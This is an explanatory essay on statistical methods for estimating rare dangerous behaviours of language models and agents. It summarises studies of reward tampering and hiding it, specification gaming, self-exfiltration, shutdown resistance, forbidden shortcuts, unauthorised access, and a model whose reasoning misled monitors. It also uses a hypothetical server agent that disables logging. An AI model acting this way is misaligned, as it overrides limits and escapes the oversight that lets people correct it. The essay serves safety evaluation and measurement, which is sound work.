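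One episode can contain several new behaviours, which makes the simple formula's estimate too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program whose hundredth run enters a long, unexplored part of the code. The number of code elements seen only once jumps to 1,021, so the formula gives a "probability" of 10.2. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element. Three of the 100 runs do, so their estimate is 3%. In tests on real software, their method's typical error was a fifth of the simple formula's.

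A search that builds on its earlier results causes the opposite and more dangerous error, an estimate of risk that is too low. Many fuzzers create new inputs by modifying earlier ones that reached new code, so their chance of finding a particular fault can rise over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimates were far too low for such fuzzers, and that an engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. People who attack AI models for a living also build on what worked before, so a Good-Turing estimate from their early attempts could be too low for the same reason.

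The estimate applies only to the kinds of input the test could have generated. For software attacks, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. If five people spent a week trying to make the server agent misbehave, their results would not support an estimate of what a well-funded group could find in a year.

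## Estimating rates too low to appear in ordinary sampling

When the company only counts the server agent's attempts to disable logging, it treats all episodes without an attempt the same, whether the chance of an attempt was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a trillion. If the company could measure those chances, or how close each episode came to an attempt, it could estimate the rate of attempts before seeing one.

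For language models, this line of work began with Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes Wu and Hilton's task as estimating how often a small model picks one particular token when it reads random text and always picks its most probable next token. Wu and Hilton measured these rates directly by running about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight kinds, then checked how well methods that needed less computation could estimate them. Later studies estimate the rates of whole answers, including harmful ones.

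### Forecasting from the highest-risk prompts

A developer can estimate a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour, by sampling many answers to it. If the behaviour is one exact sentence, the developer can instead calculate this probability exactly, however small, by multiplying the model's probabilities for the sentence's tokens.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to forecast what will happen when a model receives far more prompts than its developer tested. Much of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and the highest value tends to rise in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. To extend the pattern, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

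score = −log(−log p)

With natural logarithms, the score is about −2.6 when p is 1 in a million, −1.5 when it is 1 in 100 and 0.4 when it is 1 in 2. They then plot the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach each score. The points for high scores lie close to a straight line, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line on this plot. The maxima of many distributions approach one of three standard shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces such a line. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel shape by analogy with the way a model's errors shrink as training increases, but the analogy does not prove that the choice is correct.

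Suppose the company measures the elicitation probabilities of 1,000 tasks. Ten are at least 10^-6, and the highest is 10^-4. One run of each task would almost certainly produce no event. But between the top 1 in 100 tasks and the top 1 in 1,000, the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a fall of one third. A straight line on the plot means that the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten:

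| Number of tasks | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The same line gives the share of tasks above any chosen elicitation probability. It also gives the chance of at least one event when every task runs once.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model without the usual safeguards write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. In most of these tests the behaviour was producing one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating its probability takes little computation.

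Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were that close. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they falsely reassure the developer.

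The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of those large misses probably involved probabilities too small to matter, since the average error in absolute terms was less than two percentage points.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a developer wants to know. The researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer containing a key term as harmful. The forecast correctly exceeded 50% in 75% of the cases where no tested query had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later one did. The researchers also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Those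 forecasts were typically within about 15% of the true value, but a model's multiple-choice answers may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

Because the method uses only ten points, one unusual prompt can change the slope a great deal. If the highest elicitation probability in the company's 1,000 tasks had been 10^-3 instead of 10^-4, the forecast for a million tasks would be 42% instead of 6.5%. Jones and colleagues do not give uncertainty ranges for their forecasts.

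The test may also be too small to include prompts that trigger the behaviour. If the agent disables logging only when the disk is full, and 1 in 100,000 tasks involves a full disk, a test of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly include none of those tasks. A line fitted to the ten riskiest tasks in the test would then not reflect the risk from full disks.

A rising line also has no upper limit, so if extended far enough it always predicts a prompt that produces the behaviour nearly every time, even if no such prompt exists. This may help explain why the forecasts were slightly too high in a further test on automated attacks, and why the overestimate grew with the length of the forecast. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, an assumption that fails when attackers adapt to the model.

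### Sampling from an altered model

Elicitation probabilities are expensive to measure when many different answers would count as harmful. Angell and colleagues did it by brute force, and the gap they found for Llama-3.1-8B between one answer per request and 10,000 also appeared in four other models:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with a harmful answer, 10,000 answers each |
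|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when each is sampled once per prompt, but not when each is sampled 10,000 times, so a test with one answer per prompt can mislead a developer choosing between models.

*Importance sampling* makes such measurements cheaper. The developer samples k answers from an altered version of the model that produces the behaviour more often, then corrects for the alteration:

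estimated rate = (1/k) × the sum, over the harmful answers, of (probability of the answer under the original model) / (probability of the answer under the altered model)

An answer that the altered version gives 5,000 times as often as the original counts as 1/5,000 of an event.

Suppose the server agent disables logging in 1 run out of 10,000, always with the same command, and an altered version does so in half its runs. Each event has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 500 runs, the altered version will produce about 250 events, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, the true rate. In 500 ordinary runs, the company would have a 95% chance of seeing no event. It would need about 5 million ordinary runs to estimate the rate as precisely as with 500 altered runs.

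The reduction in samples is much smaller in practice because harmful answers and their weights vary. Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the reduction was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

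With estimates that took less compute, they could study how much wording matters. They had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the estimated rate by several powers of ten. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. A very low elicitation probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about what users will get when they ask for the same thing in their own words.

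Angell and colleagues also used some of the rewordings to forecast the risk from the others, and the forecasts were close. But they divided the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. Forecasting the risk from new requests would have been a harder test. Their forecast also uses only the range of rates already measured, so it assigns zero probability to a prompt riskier than the worst one tested.

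### How importance sampling can return a misleading zero

The formula gives the right answer on average if the altered version can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but a single estimate may still be badly wrong. Suppose the original agent disables logging with command A in 1 run out of 100,000 and with command B in 9 out of 100,000. The altered version uses A in half its runs, but B only once in a million. In 500 runs, it will almost always use A about 250 times and B never, giving an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, which is a tenth of the true rate.

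Repeating the test would not expose the error, because 1,999 out of 2,000 repeats would give the same estimate. In the other repeat, command B would appear with a weight of 90 and raise the estimate to about 18%. The estimates average to the correct value over all the repeats, but none of them is close to it.

If the altered version had avoided A as well, the estimate would have been exactly zero. Angell and colleagues report an estimate of 0.0 for one request to Qwen2.5-7B, although a rewording with nearly the same meaning had an estimated rate of 14%. Unlike a count of zero from ordinary sampling, an estimate of zero obtained this way does not put an upper bound on the original's rate. If 500 runs of the altered version contain no event, the rule of three limits the altered version's rate to 0.6%, but not the original's.

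The comparison with brute force provides little reassurance here because it left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary answers had included nothing harmful. Developers most need another method for those requests. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling. The method also estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, so the judge's mistakes affect the estimates.

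Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used importance sampling to estimate how often a small model that writes children's stories produces text that is very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cuts a story, has the model rewrite the rest, and favours new versions with a higher reading age. They combined runs that favoured higher reading ages to different degrees, then weighted the results to recover the original model's rates.

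Almost none of the 4.2 million stories from ordinary sampling had extreme reading ages. With about the same number of generated tokens, the biased runs could estimate probabilities several powers of ten lower than ordinary sampling could. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly 100%, so those are probably right only to within a power of ten.

Reading age suits this method because it changes gradually, which lets the program move towards rare texts in small steps. For a behaviour that either happens or doesn't, Dorman and colleagues recommend a substitute measure that varies smoothly and rises as the behaviour gets closer to happening.

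### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

*Splitting* also needs a graded measure. It divides the path to a rare event into levels of increasing severity and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next:

P(event) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(event, given the last level)

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to estimate how often random prompts make a model write an extremely long response, which wastes computing power. Their test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a high level of reasoning, went as follows:

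1. They sent the model 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens.
2. They made small random changes to the 100 prompts behind those responses, rejecting any change that brought the response below 878 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth of the new responses had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. They repeated the step from 1,719 tokens, and the longest tenth reached 8,118.
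4. They repeated it from 8,118 tokens, and 335 of the 1,000 responses reached the target of 20,000.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. It required 3,700 responses, because each step after the first reuses 100 earlier ones. Sampling 3,700 independent prompts would have produced about one response of that length on average, with a 29% chance of producing none.

The advantage grows as events become rarer. At a rate of 1 in a billion, the same procedure would in principle need about 8,200 responses, while ordinary sampling would need 3 billion for a 95% chance of seeing one event. Eshra and colleagues compared the method with ordinary sampling in four cases, all with much higher rates, and the averages of five runs agreed with the results from ordinary sampling. They do not claim that the method is accurate at rates as low as 1 in a billion.

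The method requires only prompts and responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. But the rate depends on the source of the random prompts. Eshra and colleagues drew 40 tokens at random from the vocabulary of a second model for each prompt, and changing the second model sometimes changed the result greatly. The estimated rate of very long responses from one Nemotron model was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.9% with another. The researchers describe their results as a common scale for comparing models, not as estimates of what users will see.

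Splitting can miss a behaviour that has no intermediate stages. The company might score each of the server agent's episodes by how much the agent interferes with log settings. If the agent disables logging only when the disk is full, and otherwise leaves the settings alone, the early levels will select tasks that involve a lot of work on logs. The search then moves away from tasks with full disks, and the estimate may be far too low or zero.

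Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They measure severity as the gap between the score the model gives the target token and the highest score it gives any other. They used Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with models of one, two and four layers and rates from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion.

Importance sampling over input texts often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Another of Wu and Hilton's methods, which recombines parts of different activations as if they were independent, avoided zeros but overestimated the rates, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was less biased, though its errors varied more from token to token. Some of the activations that splitting explores may not correspond to any real text, and nobody has shown that it works on large models. Parulekar and Liu therefore offer their estimates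 as diagnostic evidence, not as a safety certificate.

### How to score an estimate of zero

Comparing these methods requires a rule for scoring their errors, and common rules handle estimates of zero badly. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 100,000. Under squared error, an estimate of zero gets the same penalty as an estimate of 2 in 100,000, although the second is wrong only by a factor of two. Rules that use the ratio of the true rate to the estimate, or the logarithm of that ratio, give an estimate of zero an infinite penalty, so a single zero makes a method's average penalty infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a fitted formula, but fitting the formula requires the true rates, which a developer would not have.

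Parulekar and Liu add a small constant c so that the penalty for zero is large but finite. In one version of their rule, the penalty is

R − 1 − ln R, where R = (true rate + c)/(estimate + c)

If c is a hundredth of the true rate, the penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, 6.0 for one ten times too low, and 95 for an estimate of zero. This version suits safety work, where underestimates usually do more harm than overestimates. Another version penalises both about equally.

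Making c ten times smaller makes the penalty for estimating zero about ten times larger, but the ranking of the methods in the tests stayed the same when c varied over four powers of ten. The choice between versions mattered more. Splitting came first or tied for first when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised more.

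### Proven lower bounds

A developer can also prove that a rate is at least some number without seeing an event in ordinary sampling. A program can search for harmful answers and compute each one's exact probability from the model's token probabilities. The probabilities of different harmful answers can't add up to more than the total rate, so if a search finds two such answers with probabilities of 3 and 1 in 10 million, the rate is at least 4 in 10 million.

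Nazeri and colleagues search a tree of partial answers to one fixed prompt. At each step, their program takes the most promising partial answer and extends it with each of the 10 or 20 most likely next tokens. Once a partial answer counts as harmful, every continuation of it does too, so the program adds its probability to the total and stops extending it. The program uses the model's activations to judge which partial answers are promising. If that guidance is poor, the lower bound will be smaller than it could have been, but still valid.

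In one experiment with a harmful request to Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary sampling produced no harmful answers, which gave an interval of 0 to 5.2% for their rate. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the search proved that the rate was at least 4 in 10 million, so it is not zero for that prompt and those settings. Clean samples alone could not show whether the rate was zero, however many were drawn. In another experiment, the search found an unlikely opening token after which the model gave a harmful answer.

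A proven lower bound can be far below the true rate, so a tiny bound is not evidence that the rate is low. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, 8.6% of sampled answers were harmful, but the lower bound proven by search was only about 4 in a billion, roughly 20 million times lower. The bound is low because a harmful answer can be phrased in many ways, and a short search finds few of them.

The proof also depends on the definition of harm. In most of the experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained a word from a short list, so a refusal that mentioned one of the words would count too. The rule that later text can't undo harm suits a command to erase logs, but not a sentence that the model goes on to retract.

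In principle, the company could prove an upper bound in the same way, by adding up the probabilities of harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. But a model can phrase a long harmless answer in so many ways that each has a tiny probability, and the total would stay far from 1.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Access required | Rates reached in experiments | Type of result |
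|---|---|---|---|
| Counting events in N ordinary trials | Answers only | About 1/N to 3/N | Upper bound |
| Forecasting from the riskiest prompts (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | Up to 1,000 times as many prompts as tested | Estimate |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights | About 1 in 10,000, with lower estimates unchecked | Estimate |
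| Splitting on responses (Eshra and colleagues) | Answers only | About 1 in 5,000 | Estimate |
| Splitting on activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Activations | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, on tiny models | Estimate |
| Adding up harmful answers (Nazeri and colleagues) | Token probabilities, plus activations to guide the search | About 1 in a million and far below | Lower bound |

Only counting events in ordinary samples gives an upper bound on the rate. A company that must show the rate is below some limit still needs enough trials without the behaviour, even if every other method suggests the rate is tiny. The other methods are more useful for detecting an unacceptable risk early. If a forecast predicts the behaviour over a million tasks, or a proven lower bound already exceeds the tolerable rate, the company can change the agent before release without waiting for the behaviour to occur.

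The company has its own agent's model weights, so it could try all of these methods, but the studies tested them only on single answers, often short ones, and not on agents doing long tasks. Importance sampling gets harder as the text gets longer, because each sample's importance weight is a product of one probability ratio per token. If the altered version's probabilities differ from the original's by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the importance weight changes by a factor of 2.7 over 100 tokens and by a factor of about 10^43 over 10,000. An agent can easily write 10,000 tokens in one maintenance task, and a handful of episodes would then dominate the estimate.

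## What it means for a behaviour to appear from zero

A changed model sometimes shows a dangerous behaviour that the baseline never showed. An early example comes from Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), a study of reward tampering, where a model alters the code that calculates its own reward during training. A model that had learned easier ways of gaming its tasks tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 episodes and hid the tampering in 7 of them. A baseline model trained only to be helpful never attempted to tamper in 100,000 episodes.

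| Behaviour and model | Events | Episodes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering, changed model | 45 | 32,768 | 0.14% | 0.10% to 0.18% |
| Tampering with concealment, changed model | 7 | 32,768 | 0.021% | 0.009% to 0.044% |
| Tampering, baseline | 0 | 100,000 | 0% | below 0.003% |

The first two intervals are two-sided, and the last is the one-sided bound from the rule of three.

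If both models tampered at the same rate and the difference were due to chance, each event would be equally likely to fall in any of the 132,768 episodes. The probability of it falling among the changed model's 32,768 episodes would be 24.7%. The probability of all 45 events doing so would be 0.247^45, which is less than 1 in 10^27. For the 7 concealed cases, it would be about 1 in 18,000.

These figures assume the episodes are independent. Even if clustering made the 45 events equivalent to only 5 independent ones, the chance would still be about 1 in 1,100.

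### How many times higher the rate is

The changed model's rate can't be divided by the baseline's observed rate, which is zero. Analysts sometimes avoid this problem by adding half an event to each count, which here makes the changed model's rate 278 times the baseline's. Adding a whole event instead makes it 140 times. The ratio depends mostly on how much is added, so neither figure is worth quoting.

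A lower bound on the ratio avoids the problem. If the changed model's rate is R times the baseline's, each event falls among the changed model's episodes with probability

q = 32,768R / (32,768R + 100,000)

and all 45 events do so with probability q^45. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives q = 0.936 and R = 44. Any smaller ratio would put all 45 events in the changed model less than 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, then, the changed model tampers at least 44 times as often as the baseline. For concealed tampering the lower bound is about 6. Neither ratio has an upper bound, because the baseline's rate may be zero.

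Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the baseline. If Anthropic had run the changed model for millions more episodes and found the same rate, the lower bound would have risen only from 44 to about 46. Ten times as many baseline episodes, all without the behaviour, would have raised it to 443.

| Clean baseline episodes | Chance of a clean baseline at the changed model's rate | Lower bound on the ratio, all tampering | Lower bound on the ratio, concealed tampering |
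|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in a million | 4.4 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 44 | 5.7 |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 443 | 57 |

A lower bound below 1 means that the baseline could still be the worse model. With only 1,000 baseline episodes, it would have been accurate to report that tampering went from zero to 45 cases, but the two models might have tampered at the same rate. Showing any increase takes at least 2,256 baseline episodes with no tampering, or about 17,500 with no concealed tampering to show an increase in that behaviour.

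Few developers would care about a rise from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 10 billion, even though it is a hundredfold increase. In this case, the rate of 0.14% is high enough to matter, since it would mean about 1,400 events in a million uses. However, Anthropic did not claim that the models in everyday use in 2024 would tamper with their rewards in realistic settings.

### What later studies found

Milder forms of gaming have since proved common. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings where a model can score well by doing something its developers did not intend, such as inventing a summary of a missing article. Every frontier model they tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise found that frontier models gamed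 its tasks without any training on them.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models, each with one model from before and one from after reward-based training to improve reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170%. Both models in each pair had rates well above zero, so these increases can be calculated in the usual way. The increase averaged 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings.

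None of this shows that current models often rewrite their own reward code, which is more serious than gaming a task. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", partly because the rates were low and nobody had confirmed that it develops under natural conditions. This label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of reward hacking, and the models reviewed are now more than a year old.

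### Counts of self-exfiltration

Self-exfiltration, in which a model tries to copy itself out of its developer's control, also seems to have appeared in newer models. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compared newer and older models on tests of scheming, or covertly pursuing unwanted goals. In the self-exfiltration test, an early version of Claude Opus 4 went further than any model Apollo had tested before, although its plan would probably have failed.

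Such findings are hard to compare when reported as percentages without counts. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a 2024 report by OpenAI in which its model o1 attempted exfiltration in 2% of cases in one scenario. If that was 1 run out of 50, the 95% interval is 0.05% to 11%. If it was 20 out of 1,000, the interval is 1.2% to 3.1%.

The number of runs matters even more when one of the percentages is zero. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether agents make too many copies of themselves. One model did so in 0% of runs when computing resources were limited, and in 20% when it was also threatened with shutdown. With 10 runs in each condition, that would be two runs with too many copies, both under the threat. Even if the threat had no effect, two such runs would both fall in that condition about a quarter of the time. With 100 runs in each condition,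 there would be 20 such runs, and the chance of all 20 falling under the threat would be about 1 in a million.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides a fuller count for a related group of behaviours, which includes resisting shutdown and taking resources but not self-exfiltration. The study gave ten models seven realistic tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.1% to 6.3% if the runs were independent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, a rate of 17%, while the other eight models had a combined rate of 2.2%. Each model had 168 runs, so a model that never took a shortcut could still have a true rate of up to 1.8%.

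In the study's baseline condition, the official route works. Blocking that route produced 33 more events than the baseline, with 210 runs in each condition. The study recorded 86 events in total, so the most even split possible is 59 events with the route blocked and 26 with it working. If blocking the route had no effect, a split at least that uneven in the same direction would occur less than once in 3,000 tries, again assuming independence.

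### Impossible, too rare or missed

A behaviour can seem to appear from zero because the baseline could not do it, because the baseline did it too rarely for it to show up in the test, or because the baseline did it and nobody noticed. The counts can be identical in all three cases, but a developer should respond differently to each. If the baseline could not tamper with its reward, for example, training created a new danger. If the baseline tampered rarely, training amplified a behaviour that similar models may share. If the detector missed the tampering, training may have changed very little, and the developer should investigate the baseline too.

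Episodes without a behaviour cannot prove that it was impossible, which for a language model usually means that the model lacked the ability. To test for the ability, evaluators can tell the baseline model to perform the behaviour. If the model fails in 300 independent attempts, its success rate when told to try is below 1% at 95% confidence. If it succeeds, it had the ability and lacked only the inclination. For example, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that one open model, when told to copy itself, did so in 9 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse. Those runs are evidence that the model can copy itself, but they don't measure how often it would do so uninstructed. Apollo Research acknowledges that its scheming tests measure a mix of ability and inclination, so a higher rate in a newer model could reflect an increase in either or both.

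A developer can run more baseline episodes to find out whether the behaviour was possible but rare, although a rate of 1 in a million calls for about three million episodes. A developer with access to both models can instead take the commands that the changed model wrote and calculate how likely the baseline was to write them in the same situations. If a command's probability is above zero, the behaviour was possible, and the probabilities give a proven lower bound on the baseline's rate in those situations. A gradual rise in the behaviour's rate across versions of the model saved during training also suggests that it was already present at a low rate.

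Sometimes a behaviour is rare only because the test seldom creates the situation that prompts it. Anthropic's first scan of its cybersecurity tests found about 2 incidents of unauthorised access per 100,000 transcripts. Anthropic later recreated the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident, in which the model faced mixed signs of whether its surroundings were real and had no permitted way to finish the task. In these conditions, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its pre-release tests had not revealed this because they had never included such an exercise. In UK AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. UK AISI rightly did not conclude that the models never would, because they may have recognised the tests and because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

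The same incidents at Anthropic show how a behaviour can be present but missed. The first scan found three incidents, which involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. It missed a fourth, which involved an early version of the older Opus 4.6, so unauthorised access seemed to have begun with Opus 4.7.

A developer can check for missed events by running staged events through the old detector and by running the best current detector on old transcripts. Even a new detector may fail on the cases that matter most. Anthropic found that its new monitors of models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

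Missed events probably don't explain the whole difference in the reward-tampering counts. At the changed model's rate, the baseline's 100,000 episodes would have contained about 137 events, and even a detector that caught only 1 in 40 would have had a 97% chance of flagging at least one. But such a detector could easily have missed a handful of events, so the baseline's true rate may have been above zero.

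### How a smooth rise can look like a sudden start

Suppose the server agent's rate of disabling logging starts at 1 in 100 million and grows tenfold with each generation of the model. The company tests every generation with 10,000 episodes, and its customers then run the agent a million times.

| Generation | True rate | Expected events in the test | Chance that the test shows any event | Expected events in a million uses |
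|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1% | 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 6 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 1,000 |

The first four tests will all be clean 89% of the time, and the first five will all be clean 33% of the time. In the second case, the company sees five zeros and then about ten attempts in the sixth test, even though the rate has grown by the same factor from each test to the next.

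Each clean test gave a correct upper bound of 0.03% on the rate, but a row of zeros was not evidence that nothing was changing. Customers would probably encounter the behaviour in generation 3 or 4, before the company found it in testing.

The generation in which the behaviour appears to start also depends on the size of the test. With a million episodes per generation, the first event would probably come in generation 3 or 4, but with only 100 it would probably come around generation 7.

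Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, calls a run of zeros caused by sample size an "empty-tail artifact". Mao set a software tool to fail at eight rates, from 1 in 5 down to 1 in 10,000, and measured how much three small language models wrote about each failure. Mao hypothesised that explanations would get longer as failures became rarer, and then collapse. In an early version of the analysis, the tool never failed at the three lowest rates, so the models had no failures to explain, and the resulting zeros looked like a sharp collapse. When Mao forced a failure in every set of trials, the explanations levelled off at 17 to 19 words.

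All 90 sets of trials at those three rates were empty. With 50 trials in each set, the chance that a set is empty is (1 − p)^50, which is 95% at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 99.5% at 1 in 10,000. If the sets had been independent, the chance that all 90 would be empty would have been about 9%. But the sets at each rate shared a random seed, so they probably had the same sequence of successes and failures, which makes 90 empty sets unsurprising. Mao's advice to look at the number of events behind each point on a curve also applies to a curve that appears to start from zero.

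### The debate about emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar argument about the abilities of language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that such abilities can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, and suggested that even larger models might gain more abilities.

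Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers measure performance. One cause is a test with too few questions to detect a low success rate. When they generated more arithmetic questions, every model they tested in the GPT-3 family scored above chance, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do the task.

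Another cause is a score that counts an answer as correct only if every step is right. If a model gets each of five tokens right with probability x, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability x^5. As x rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.001% to 0.24%, 3%, 17% and 59%. Two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Dangerous behaviour that requires many successful steps, such as self-exfiltration, could appear just as abruptly while the model improves gradually at each step.

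Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) object in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that switching to a more lenient score does not explain a jump in the score people care about. This applies to dangerous behaviour too, since customers lose their logs only if the agent completes the act. They therefore kept the strict score and sampled answers to each question until the model got one right, up to a limit of about 100,000. Small models that score zero on ordinary tests had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and those rates rose steadily with model size. They used results from the smaller models to predict the code-writing score of a model with 2.4 billion parameters almost exactly.

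### The case for real thresholds

Better measurement does not remove every jump. On some tasks, Hu and colleagues found success rates that rose smoothly but accelerated more than the standard formula allows. A forecast from the early rates would have been too low. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues in which abilities appeared once a model's error in predicting text fell below a threshold. The threshold remained when they used continuous scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others.

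Perhaps the clearest evidence comes from Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, who trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting values. The task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. When the models had too few layers, no run learned to do it. At three layers, the runs suddenly split into a group that could do the task and a group that could not. The split remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. As the models grew further, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

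The experiment partly supports both sides. Models below a certain size could not learn the task. But a researcher who trained one model of each size would usually have seen the jump at a larger size, where success was the most common result. A developer who trains one large model per generation is in the same position. If a fifth of training runs at the current size would produce a dangerous behaviour, a single run has an 80% chance of not producing it, and the behaviour may then seem to begin with the next generation.

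It is uncertain how far this applies to dangerous behaviour. The experiments tested abilities, mostly in small models, while dangerous behaviour also depends on inclination. Training can change a model's inclinations without changing its size, and the reward-tampering study compared kinds of training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues leave open whether gaming increases gradually during training or jumps at certain points.

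The answer affects how much warning a developer can expect. A larger test can detect a gradual rise earlier, but it can't give advance notice of a behaviour whose true rate was zero until the latest version. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent jump still appears with a different score, with different prompts, and when easy and hard cases are analysed separately, and then looking for a mechanism inside the model that explains it. For the server agent, the company could examine tasks with full disks separately, because attempts to disable logging may have been rising in those tasks for several generations without showing in the average.

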